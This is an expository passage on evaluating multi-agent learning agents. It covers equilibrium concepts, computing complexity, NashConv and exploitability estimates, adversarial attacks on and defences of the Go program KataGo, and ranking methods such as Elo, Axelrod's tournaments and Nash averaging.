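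This result depends on who meets whom, so it doesn't settle the matter in favour of risk dominance, even as a prediction. Skyrms describes a group in which everyone interacts with one central figure who rarely changes strategy, and the group hunts stag about half the time. In another model, players learn which partners to seek out, and stag hunters find each other. If players choose partners quickly and occasionally copy whoever is doing best, the whole group can end up hunting stag. Skyrms also cites experiments in which people hunt stag despite the risk. The payoff table is the same in all these cases, so no rule based only on the payoffs can predict every outcome.

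In the battle of the sexes, neither rule selects an equilibrium, because neither equilibrium is better for both people and the products of the losses are equal, at 2 each. People often solve such problems with what Thomas Schelling called focal points, options that stand out for reasons outside the game. Two strangers who have to meet in New York without talking first might both think of noon at Grand Central Station. Separately trained agents may lack the shared background that makes an option stand out, and a researcher who supplies it adds something to the game.

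### Correlated equilibrium and the game of Chicken

Two people who disagree about opera and football could also toss a coin and both follow the result. Robert Aumann introduced the general form of this idea in 1974 as the correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution $\sigma$ and privately tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. Formally, for each player $i$, each recommended action $a_i$ and each alternative $a_i'$,

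$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. If the players' actions in $\sigma$ are independent of each other, this is the same condition as for a Nash equilibrium.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
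|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver swerves with probability 2/3. If the other driver swerves with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $6p + 2(1-p)$ for swerving and $7p$ for going straight, and these are equal at $p = 2/3$. Each driver then averages 14/3, or about 4.67, and the two crash one time in nine.

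Now suppose a signal selects each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3. A driver who hears "go straight" knows that the other will swerve, so obeying yields 7 and swerving would yield 6. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to go straight or swerve, so obeying yields 4 on average and going straight would yield 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, they never crash, and each averages 5.

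A signal that selects "both swerve" half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time does even better, at 5.25 each. Garrido-Merchán confirms that no correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total. Under this signal, a driver told to swerve is indifferent between swerving and going straight, so selecting "both swerve" more often would tempt that driver to go straight.

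A coarse correlated equilibrium has a weaker condition. Each player must decide whether to follow the signal before hearing it, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed action:

$$\sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

The two conditions are equivalent when two players have two actions each, but they can differ with three actions. Suppose a signal in rock-paper-scissors always assigns both players the same randomly chosen move. If they follow it, they always draw and score zero. A player who ignores the signal and always plays rock also averages zero, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player assigned rock knows that the other will play rock and can win with paper, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

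Coarse correlated equilibria are important because simple learning rules reach them. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is how much more it would have earned with the best single action, if everyone else had acted as they did:

$$\text{Regret}_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\big]$$

If every player's average regret goes to zero, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. To reach correlated equilibria, players need to eliminate swap regret, a stronger form that allows a different replacement for each action they took.

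Nash equilibrium has no comparable result. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied learning rules that use a player's own payoffs and the others' observed play, but not the others' payoffs. They proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic, memoryless rule of this kind converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Rules with some memory and randomness can do better in certain classes of games.

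### What the signal assumes

The drivers in Chicken need a random source that both can read when they act. Each driver must know how the source works, trust that the other is using it, and see only their own part of the message. Two policies trained together can use a shared random seed for this. But if one of them later plays with agents it wasn't trained with, the seed is useless unless those agents have it too.

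Aumann later gave an argument that doesn't need a mediator. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) shows that if players maximise their expected payoffs given what they know, the outcome is a correlated equilibrium. The argument assumes that the players share a common prior, so that any difference in their beliefs comes from a difference in information, which for Aumann includes experience and upbringing.

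The stag hunt shows why this assumption matters. Suppose one hunter is sure that both will hunt stag and the other is sure that both will hunt hare. Each chooses the best action given its own belief, and the stag hunter gets 0 every time. No correlated equilibrium allows this, because a hunter advised to hunt stag will obey only if the other hunts stag at least three-quarters of the time when that advice is given. A common prior rules out such mismatched expectations, but two agents from separate training runs can easily have them.

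Even a perfect signal does not settle which equilibrium to choose. Correlated equilibria include every Nash equilibrium and every mixture of Nash equilibria, so there are more to choose from. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule that selects exactly one correlated equilibrium, the distribution that is most spread out by a particular measure of entropy. Rescaling a player's payoffs does not change the selection.

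In the stag hunt, this rule has both hunters hunt stag with probability 15/36 and both hunt hare with probability 11/36. Each of the two mismatches has probability 5/36. Each hunter's expected payoff is 3, the same as a hunter could guarantee by hunting hare. The rule gives a unique answer, but that is not evidence that the play is good.

### How hard equilibria are to compute

Even a researcher who would accept any equilibrium may be unable to find one. The relevant complexity class is PPAD, a set of search problems that always have a solution, though the proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it. The hardest problems in this class are called PPAD-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves them in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and researchers widely believe that none exists.

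| Game | What to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum, given as a payoff table | Nash equilibrium | Polynomial time |
| Two-player general-sum, given as a payoff table | Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| General-sum, given as a payoff table | Correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | Polynomial time in the size of the table |
| General-sum Markov game | Stationary coarse correlated equilibrium | PPAD-hard, even with two players |
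| General-sum Markov game | Non-stationary coarse correlated equilibrium | Polynomial time |

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is hard for games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. These results concern the worst case as games grow, so one can still solve Chicken by hand or find a fast method for a class of games with special structure.

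Correlated equilibria are easier to compute because their conditions are linear inequalities in $\sigma$, which linear programming can handle. But the payoff table may be huge. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions.

In a Markov game, the difficulty of finding an equilibrium also depends on what information a policy can use. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A non-stationary policy may also use the number of steps played, and some policies use the full history. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find, even approximately. The result holds for two players who take turns, with the discount factor and the allowed error both fixed.

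This hardness result needs no further assumption if the equilibrium condition must hold from every state. If the condition only has to hold on average over the starting states, hardness at a fixed level of error depends on an unproved conjecture known as "PCP for PPAD".

Players take turns in this construction, so a signal has no simultaneous choices to coordinate. Every coarse correlated equilibrium then amounts to a Nash equilibrium, and the hardness might have come only from the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*. They studied games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls how the state changes. Correlation makes a difference in these games, yet computing a coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete, even with two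 actions per player.

Non-stationary equilibria are easier to compute because an algorithm can work backwards from the last step. It finds a coarse correlated equilibrium for that step, treats the resulting payoffs as the value of reaching it, and then solves the step before, so the future values are already fixed at each stage. A stationary policy has no last step to start from, since the same rule determines both the current choice and the future values that choice depends on.

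A game that goes on forever needs a cut-off, and discounting makes one possible. Daskalakis and colleagues stop after $\log(1/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 460 steps, and the policy may need a different rule for each step.

Working backwards requires the full rules of the game. V-learning, a family of methods from 2021, learns from play instead. The amount of play it needs depends on the largest number of actions any one player has, not on the number of joint actions. In the ten-player example, each player has five actions, while there are almost ten million joint actions. V-learning's policies depend on the history of play and require players to share random numbers. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that also requires shared random numbers, but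 its policies depend only on the state and the step number.

The difficulty of computing an equilibrium is a weaker objection to using equilibrium as a standard than the existence of multiple equilibria. Perfect play in chess is also infeasible to compute, but it is well defined. A researcher can test whether a given set of policies is close to equilibrium without being able to compute one from scratch, because finding one agent's best response to the others' fixed, stationary policies is a single-agent problem.

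### Choosing the aim before the measure

Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager objected in 2007 that researchers in multi-agent learning often fail to say what question they are trying to answer. Garrido-Merchán considers the criticism still unanswered in November 2026, and proposes that researchers first describe where the agents will be used, including whether they share a random signal and whether their partners are known, then choose a target that makes sense there and use that target to determine the measure.

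For a bidding agent in a repeated advertising auction, Garrido-Merchán suggests coarse correlated equilibrium as the target, measured by how much a bidder could gain by always using one fixed action. If the target were correlated equilibrium, the measure would also have to include gains from swaps, in which the bidder replaces one action with another whenever it is recommended. For example, suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors are always recommended the same move, with each move equally likely. Neither player could gain by always using one fixed move, but either could gain a point in every round by playing the move that beats its recommendation.

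Chicken shows how much the choice matters. The last column in this table is the most that either driver could gain by deviating alone.

| Behaviour | Total payoff | Lower of the two payoffs | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| One swerves, the other goes straight | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 9.33 | 4.67 | 0 |
| Signal with three equal outcomes | 10 | 5 | 0 |
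| Both go straight | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the game of Chicken, total payoff is highest when both drivers swerve. That behaviour is less stable than one driver giving way to the other, which ranks fourth by total payoff and is much worse for the driver who swerves. The only result common to all the measures is that crashing is bad.

**Welfare.** The total payoff is a natural target for a designer who controls all the agents, such as the operator of a fleet. It is less suitable when the agents belong to different people, because it adds rewards that may have no common unit. If the first driver's payoffs in Chicken were ten times as large, the equilibria would stay the same, but the outcome with the highest total would change from both drivers swerving, which would now give 66, to the first driver going straight while the second swerves, which would give 72.

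John Nash's bargaining solution avoids this problem by multiplying the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If the drivers would crash without an agreement, both should swerve, whatever the scale. However, the answer can depend on what we assume the players would get without an agreement. Welfare also describes the whole group, so a high total does not show which agent deserves the credit.

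Regret applies to one agent at a time, and learning can drive it to zero, but it holds the other players' actions fixed. Suppose an agent always cooperates with a partner that uses grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It earns 3 per round, but defecting against the same sequence of actions would have earned 5, so its regret is 2 per round. But the partner would have stopped cooperating after the first defection. Two agents that always defect have no regret, yet they earn only 1 each per round. In games where an agent's actions affect what others do later, low regret can therefore be a sign of bad play.

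**Potential games.** Another response is to study only games with better mathematical properties. In a potential game, whenever one player changes its action, the same function $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If players keep making changes that benefit them, $\Phi$ keeps rising, and in a finite game they must eventually stop at an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially many steps. Researchers have proved that in Markov games with a similar structure, agents converge to a Nash equilibrium when they learn independently by policy gradient, the method behind many of the platforms' algorithms.

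The stag hunt is a potential game. Its potential is 0 when both hunt stag, −1 when they split up, and 2 when both hunt hare, so the equilibrium with the lower payoffs has the highest potential. Restricting attention to potential games can guarantee that learning converges, but the outcome may still be poor. The restriction also excludes matching pennies and every other finite game in which all equilibria require randomizing.

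Meulemans and colleagues try to change which equilibrium agents reach. Their agents observe many episodes in a row, so they can see how other agents learn and influence what those agents learn next. Each agent is trained to maximize its total return over the whole series. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, including one that requires coordination over many steps. This is progress on the selection problem, but calling the result an improvement assumes that higher returns for the players are better, which is a judgement from outside equilibrium theory.

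A researcher can also give up on equilibrium and instead look for the agent that does best among a fixed population of other players, an alternative that Zhang and colleagues describe. This gives every game a well-defined goal, but somebody has to choose the population, and an agent that does best in one population may do badly in another.

Equilibrium still has a narrower use under this approach. Gemp and colleagues describe equilibrium concepts as a guide to strategic play outside two-player zero-sum games, but not necessarily a full answer. When agents can revise their policies after release, their behaviour may not last if any of them would gain by changing it. In Chicken, the drivers get the highest total payoff when both swerve, but each would gain 1 by going straight while the other swerves. A researcher who wants both drivers to swerve would have to report both the total payoff and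 this gain.

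## Measuring how much a player could gain by deviating

In Chicken, a researcher can use the payoff table to calculate what a driver would gain by switching actions while the other driver's action stays the same. In a game with millions of states, the researcher has to search for the best alternative policy. Researchers report the result as exploitability, which is used for two-player zero-sum games, or NashConv, which applies to any game.

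### Exploitability and NashConv

Take a two-player zero-sum game with value $v$, where $u(x, y)$ is the first player's expected payoff. The exploitability of the first player's policy $x$ is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value:

$$\text{expl}(x) = v - \min_{y'} u(x, y')$$

In matching pennies, always showing heads has an exploitability of 1, and choosing at random has an exploitability of 0.

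NashConv adds up what every player could gain by switching alone to a best response, written $\mathrm{BR}_i$:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \big[V_i(\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\big]$$

This measure is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. If it is at most $\epsilon$, no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy.

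In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs cancel out of the sum, which leaves

$$\text{NashConv}(x, y) = \max_{x'} u(x', y) - \min_{y'} u(x, y') = \text{expl}(x) + \text{expl}(y)$$

A researcher can therefore compute NashConv without knowing the value of the game, as *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out. The score also splits into one number per policy, and each number limits how much that policy can lose to any opponent. In general-sum games the score can't be split this way, because what a player could gain depends on what the others are doing, so it describes only the set of policies as a whole.

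Papers define "exploitability" differently. Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the largest gain available to any one player. Scores from two papers may differ for this reason alone.

### NashConv in the stag hunt

The table applies NashConv to three outcomes of Skyrms's stag hunt.

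| Behaviour | Payoffs | Gains from switching alone | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Both hunt hare | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| One hunts stag, the other hare | 0, 3 | 3, 1 | 4 |

The first two rows have the same score, although one gives each hunter a higher payoff, because NashConv measures how stable the behaviour is, not how good it is. It can even give a better score to the worse outcome. Suppose each hunter goes after the stag nine times in ten. Each averages 3.54 and could get 3.6 by always hunting stag, so NashConv is 0.12. If both always hunt hare, NashConv is 0, the best possible score, but each earns only 3.

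The third row shows what can happen with new partners. Two laboratories, one with a pair of stag hunters and the other with a pair of hare hunters, can both report a NashConv of 0, but a stag hunter can still do badly when paired with a hare hunter. In a two-player zero-sum game, a NashConv of 0 would guarantee each player at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent.

Like total payoff, the score depends on the units of reward. Multiplying the stag hunter's payoffs in the third row by ten would raise NashConv from 4 to 31.

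### Exact answers in small games

In a small game, a program can find a best response to fixed policies by working backwards from the end. At each decision, the program weights each hidden possibility, such as the opponent's cards, by how likely it is under the opponent's policy, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The best responder knows the opponent's policy but not the opponent's cards, so it must act the same way in all situations that look the same to it.

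Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, compute NashConv this way for Leduc poker, a simplified poker game, and for a version of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. The calculation is very fast for small games. Timbers and colleagues computed a best response in Leduc poker in 30 microseconds, while their learning method took 150 seconds. But the program has to go through the entire game. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and the no-limit version, with about $10^{160}$, is too large.

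### Training a best responder

For larger games, researchers freeze the policies they want to test, train a new agent to replace one of them, and record how much more reward it gets than the original. They repeat this for the other players and add up the gains. In MPE's predator-prey, for example, they would train new prey against the frozen predators, then new predators against the frozen prey.

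The trained agent $b$ can do no better than a true best response:

$$V_i(b, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \;\le\; V_i(\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)$$

The recorded gain is therefore a lower bound on what the player could gain by deviating, apart from random error in the averages. A large gain shows that a policy has a weakness, but a small one may only mean that the responder trained badly.

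Timbers and colleagues tested their method on three very simple policies in a reduced form of no-limit Texas hold'em, for which they could calculate the exact answers. Their responder combines a neural network with look-ahead search that can use the opponent's policy. They compared it with an older poker method, which uses a shallow search and assumes the opponent will only call from then on. The scores are in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game.

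| Policy | True NashConv | Found by the trained responder | Found by the poker method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Act at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The trained responder found only 69 per cent of the weakness of always calling. It estimated that always calling is 0.11 worse than always folding, but the true difference is 0.83. The poker method estimated the weakness of always calling well because its assumption was exactly right for that policy, but it missed about a third of the weakness of random play.

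Ordinary matches can understate an agent's exploitability even more. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker with A2C, a standard learning algorithm, and its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than that of random play. An opponent playing very close to equilibrium won only about 30 per cent of what a best responder could have won from the agent.

A responder that always loses gets no signal to learn from. In chess, Timbers and colleagues could exploit their own version of the program AlphaZero when it had trained for 50,000 updates, but not for 100,000 or more, because the responder never won at the start. The later versions could still be beaten, since the final one lost to stronger settings of the chess program Stockfish.

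One remedy is to start training the responder from the tested agent's own networks, which already play well. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) does this in a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy, and also trains a responder that treats the agent as a black box. Another remedy is to train several responders and keep the best. In their larger games, Holeček and Lisý train ten for each seat, with 3,000 updates each, and evaluate each over 100,000 games. They warn that the scores are comparable only between policies tested with the same training budget.

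### The attack on KataGo

The best-known trained responders play Go, a two-player zero-sum game in which programs had long surpassed people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. Their adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies during its search. They first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo so that it had something to learn from.

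The first adversary, trained with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute, won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from making such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against this patched version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. The table shows this adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo. In the table, a visit is one step of KataGo's look-ahead search.

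| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before it lost its ring of stones. The adversary can beat KataGo but loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

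Two perfect players who alternate colours would each win half their games. If the adversary also played both colours equally often, its 97.3 per cent win rate means that KataGo's exploitability was at least about 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50. This weakness did not show in KataGo's record against ordinary opponents.

Exploitability alone would still be a poor summary of KataGo's ability. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play can be as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit. Finding the ring attack took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo, whereas beating a program that always resigns takes none.

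### Attempts to defend it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move.

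In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer, to test whether the old design was causing the weakness. They then tested each defended program against adversaries trained specifically to beat it.

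| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. Another adversary used an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

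The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. These results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, and later versions may be more robust.

The final defender from the nine rounds could usually beat all eight earlier adversaries, so a researcher who tested it only against those would have judged it nearly safe. A responder trained against one version of a policy is therefore a poor test of the next version, and each new policy needs its own search for weaknesses.

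### What more players add

With more than two players, a researcher may need to train a separate responder for each seat, because seats can differ in role or order of play. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about hidden digits. For the three-player version, they trained one responder for each position in the bidding order, with copies of Solly in the other two seats. The responders earned about 0.25 units per round, compared with about 1.0 against an early version of Solly, and their position made no material difference.

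In Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory, the weaknesses were larger. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) reports that a trained responder scored at least 42 per cent against copies of SearchBot-clone, where an equal share would be 14.3 per cent. SearchBot-clone is a fast imitation of the paper's main agent, SearchBot, which is almost certainly harder to exploit.

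These tests change one player at a time, so they don't measure what several players could do together. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three choose at random, everyone averages zero and nobody can gain by switching alone, so NashConv is 0. But suppose two of them secretly toss a shared coin and always show the same side. Whatever the third player does, it differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round. So even in a zero-sum game, a NashConv of 0 doesn't guarantee that a player won't lose to opponents who coordinate. Solly's score has the same limitation, because Solly was never tested against two opponents working together.

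NashConv does not count what players could gain by switching together. In the stag hunt, two hare hunters would each gain 1 if both changed to stag. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group can switch together in a way that benefits all its members. Both players hunting stag is a strong equilibrium, but many games have none. One example is the one-round prisoner's dilemma, where both players would gain by abandoning mutual defection together.

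The computation needed to test every group grows quickly with the number of players. Seven players can form 127 groups, counting single players, and each group's responders have to learn to work together. The choice is easier in team games, where the team is the natural group to test. Three predators might each gain nothing by changing strategy alone, yet catch far more prey by changing together. Training a new pack together against the frozen prey would reveal this.

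Groups can make a policy look better or worse than it is. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warns that agents could get low exploitability without playing well, for example by following a fixed script and "uniting to defeat any deviator". This threat would keep every trained responder's score low, but it would not protect an agent among players who did not know the script.

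### Estimates in general-sum games since 2025

Recent work on very large groups treats the agents as interchangeable to avoid training a responder for each one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for thousands of agents, freezes all but one agent, trains three responders in its place using different methods, and keeps the best result. *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025) also trains a responder for one representative agent. It reports that agent's gain as an approximate NashConv, although the formula sums every agent's gain and would give a value 100 times as large for 100 identical agents.

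Adalat and colleagues estimated NashConv in eight small general-sum games, including a repeated stag hunt and three games adapted from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. Each agent's payoff was its probability of achieving a stated goal, so all gains were on the same scale. They took each agent in turn and trained it further from its current policy while the others stayed frozen, using the same algorithm and a fixed training budget. They treated a total gain of up to 0.05 as negligible, and seven of the eight selected sets of policies were within that limit. The eighth, from a game about harvesting apples, scored 0.206.

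Adalat and colleagues say that a low estimated NashConv does not certify an equilibrium, and one of their own results is an example. In a two-player pursuit game, the intruder escaped in almost every test episode, and the estimated NashConv was 0.000. But they calculated that the game's minimax value for the guard is about 0.13. A best-responding guard would therefore have caught this intruder at least about 13 per cent of the time, so the true NashConv must have been at least about 0.13. The extra training probably missed this gain because a guard that never catches anyone gets no reward to learn from. Timbers and colleagues had the same problem in chess.

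## Ranking agents from tournament results

NashConv scores a set of policies, but researchers often have a dozen agents and want to rank them. They usually run a tournament in which every agent plays every other, and collect the results in a payoff table with a row and a column for each agent. Each cell holds the row agent's average result against the column agent, such as its win rate or return. If a match has more than two seats, the table needs a dimension for each seat.

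The table is a small game, called an empirical game or meta-game. Each player's only move is to choose which agent to send into the match, and the corresponding cell gives the payoff. A ranking method turns the table into one number per agent. The simplest method averages each row, which treats all opponents as equally likely.

### Elo and TrueSkill

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess. Each player $i$ has a rating $r_i$, and the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

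$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

After a match, the rating moves towards the result:

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta\,(S_{ij} - \hat{p}_{ij})$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a draw, and the step size $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. A player rated 1500 has a 24 per cent chance against one rated 1700. With a step size of 32, the weaker player gains about 24 points for a win and drops about 8 for a loss.

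In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In a full tournament, an agent's rating therefore depends on how many matches it won but not on which opponents it beat.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online games, uses a similar model but tracks how uncertain each rating is. It represents each player's skill as a bell curve that narrows as results come in, so a match moves a newcomer's rating more than a veteran's. It can also rate teams and use the finishing order of many-player matches, so it suits contests like Neural MMO's.

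### Rock, paper, scissors and the second rock

Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper, and a third always plays scissors, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three average 0 and have the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts a 50 per cent chance in every pairing, although every result is certain. No other set of ratings would do better, because rock would have to be rated above scissors, scissors above paper, and paper above rock. Game theorists call such a relationship non-transitive.

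Real agents form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network 70 per cent of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60 per cent of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended Elo, which represents cycles with extra numbers for each player, predicted the right favourite in all three, but it doesn't produce a ranking because each agent has several numbers instead of one.

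Now suppose someone enters a second copy of rock. The averages below leave out matches between an agent and itself.

| Agent | Average with one rock | Average with two rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | 0 | −1/3 |

Paper now leads, although no agent plays any differently. Elo would rate paper about 92 points above rock, and scissors about 92 points below rock. It would then predict that paper beats scissors 74 per cent of the time, although paper loses every match against scissors.

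Adding copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when the results contain no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. With one copy of each agent, Elo predicts that A beats C about 78 per cent of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction drops to about 63 per cent. Near-copies are common because researchers often enter several snapshots from one training run or several variants of one algorithm.

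### A prisoner's dilemma tournament

In a general-sum game, copies of a program can change which kind of behaviour ranks first. For example, three programs enter a tournament in which each match is ten rounds of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table gives the row program's total against each opponent, including a copy of itself.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit-for-tat |
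|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always defects** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

With one entry of each strategy, the defector averages 24.7, tit-for-tat 23 and the cooperator 20. With three copies of tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat averages 25.8, the cooperator 24 and the defector 20.4. The defector falls from first to last because it can exploit a smaller share of its opponents. A single extra copy of tit-for-tat puts tit-for-tat ahead of the defector, by 24.75 to 22.

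Elo ratings would not reflect this change, because they depend only on who scored more in each match. The defector outscores the cooperator by 50 to 0 and tit-for-tat by 14 to 9, so it ranks first however many copies enter. Tit-for-tat never outscores an opponent. It does well by earning 30 points in matches where its partner also earns 30, and Elo treats those matches as draws. Elo suits games in which one side wins and the other loses, such as FightLadder's fighting games.

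Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, ran the best-known tournaments of this kind around 1980. For the first, he invited researchers to submit programs for a 200-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, and each program also played a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, came first among 14 entries and a program that moved at random. Axelrod published the results, then held a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit-for-tat also won.

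Axelrod's own results show that a strategy's rank depends heavily on the other entries, though many readers took tit-for-tat's success as evidence that it is a good rule in general. He found that tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. When someone entered it in the second, it came 24th. In 2015 Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Andrew Colman reanalysed data from the first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs Axelrod had chosen.

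A team from the University of Southampton exploited this dependence in an anniversary tournament in 2004. It entered 60 programs that recognised each other by their opening moves. Most of them then lowered their own scores to raise those of a chosen few. Southampton's programs took the top three places.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. The input is each pair's win probability $p_{ij}$, which they convert to log-odds:

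$$A_{ij} = \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}$$

An even match has log-odds of 0, and swapping the two agents reverses the sign. Two imaginary players choose agents $i$ and $j$, and the first player receives the log-odds $A_{ij}$ from the second. This is a two-player zero-sum game, and its Nash equilibrium is a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. If the game has several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one that spreads probability most evenly, as measured by entropy. An agent's score is its average log-odds against that mixture.

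Suppose three agents, rock, paper and scissors, each beat one of the others 99 per cent of the time. The equilibrium gives each agent a weight of 1/3, and all three score 0. If we add a second rock, the two rocks get 1/6 each, paper and scissors keep 1/3 each, and every agent still scores 0.

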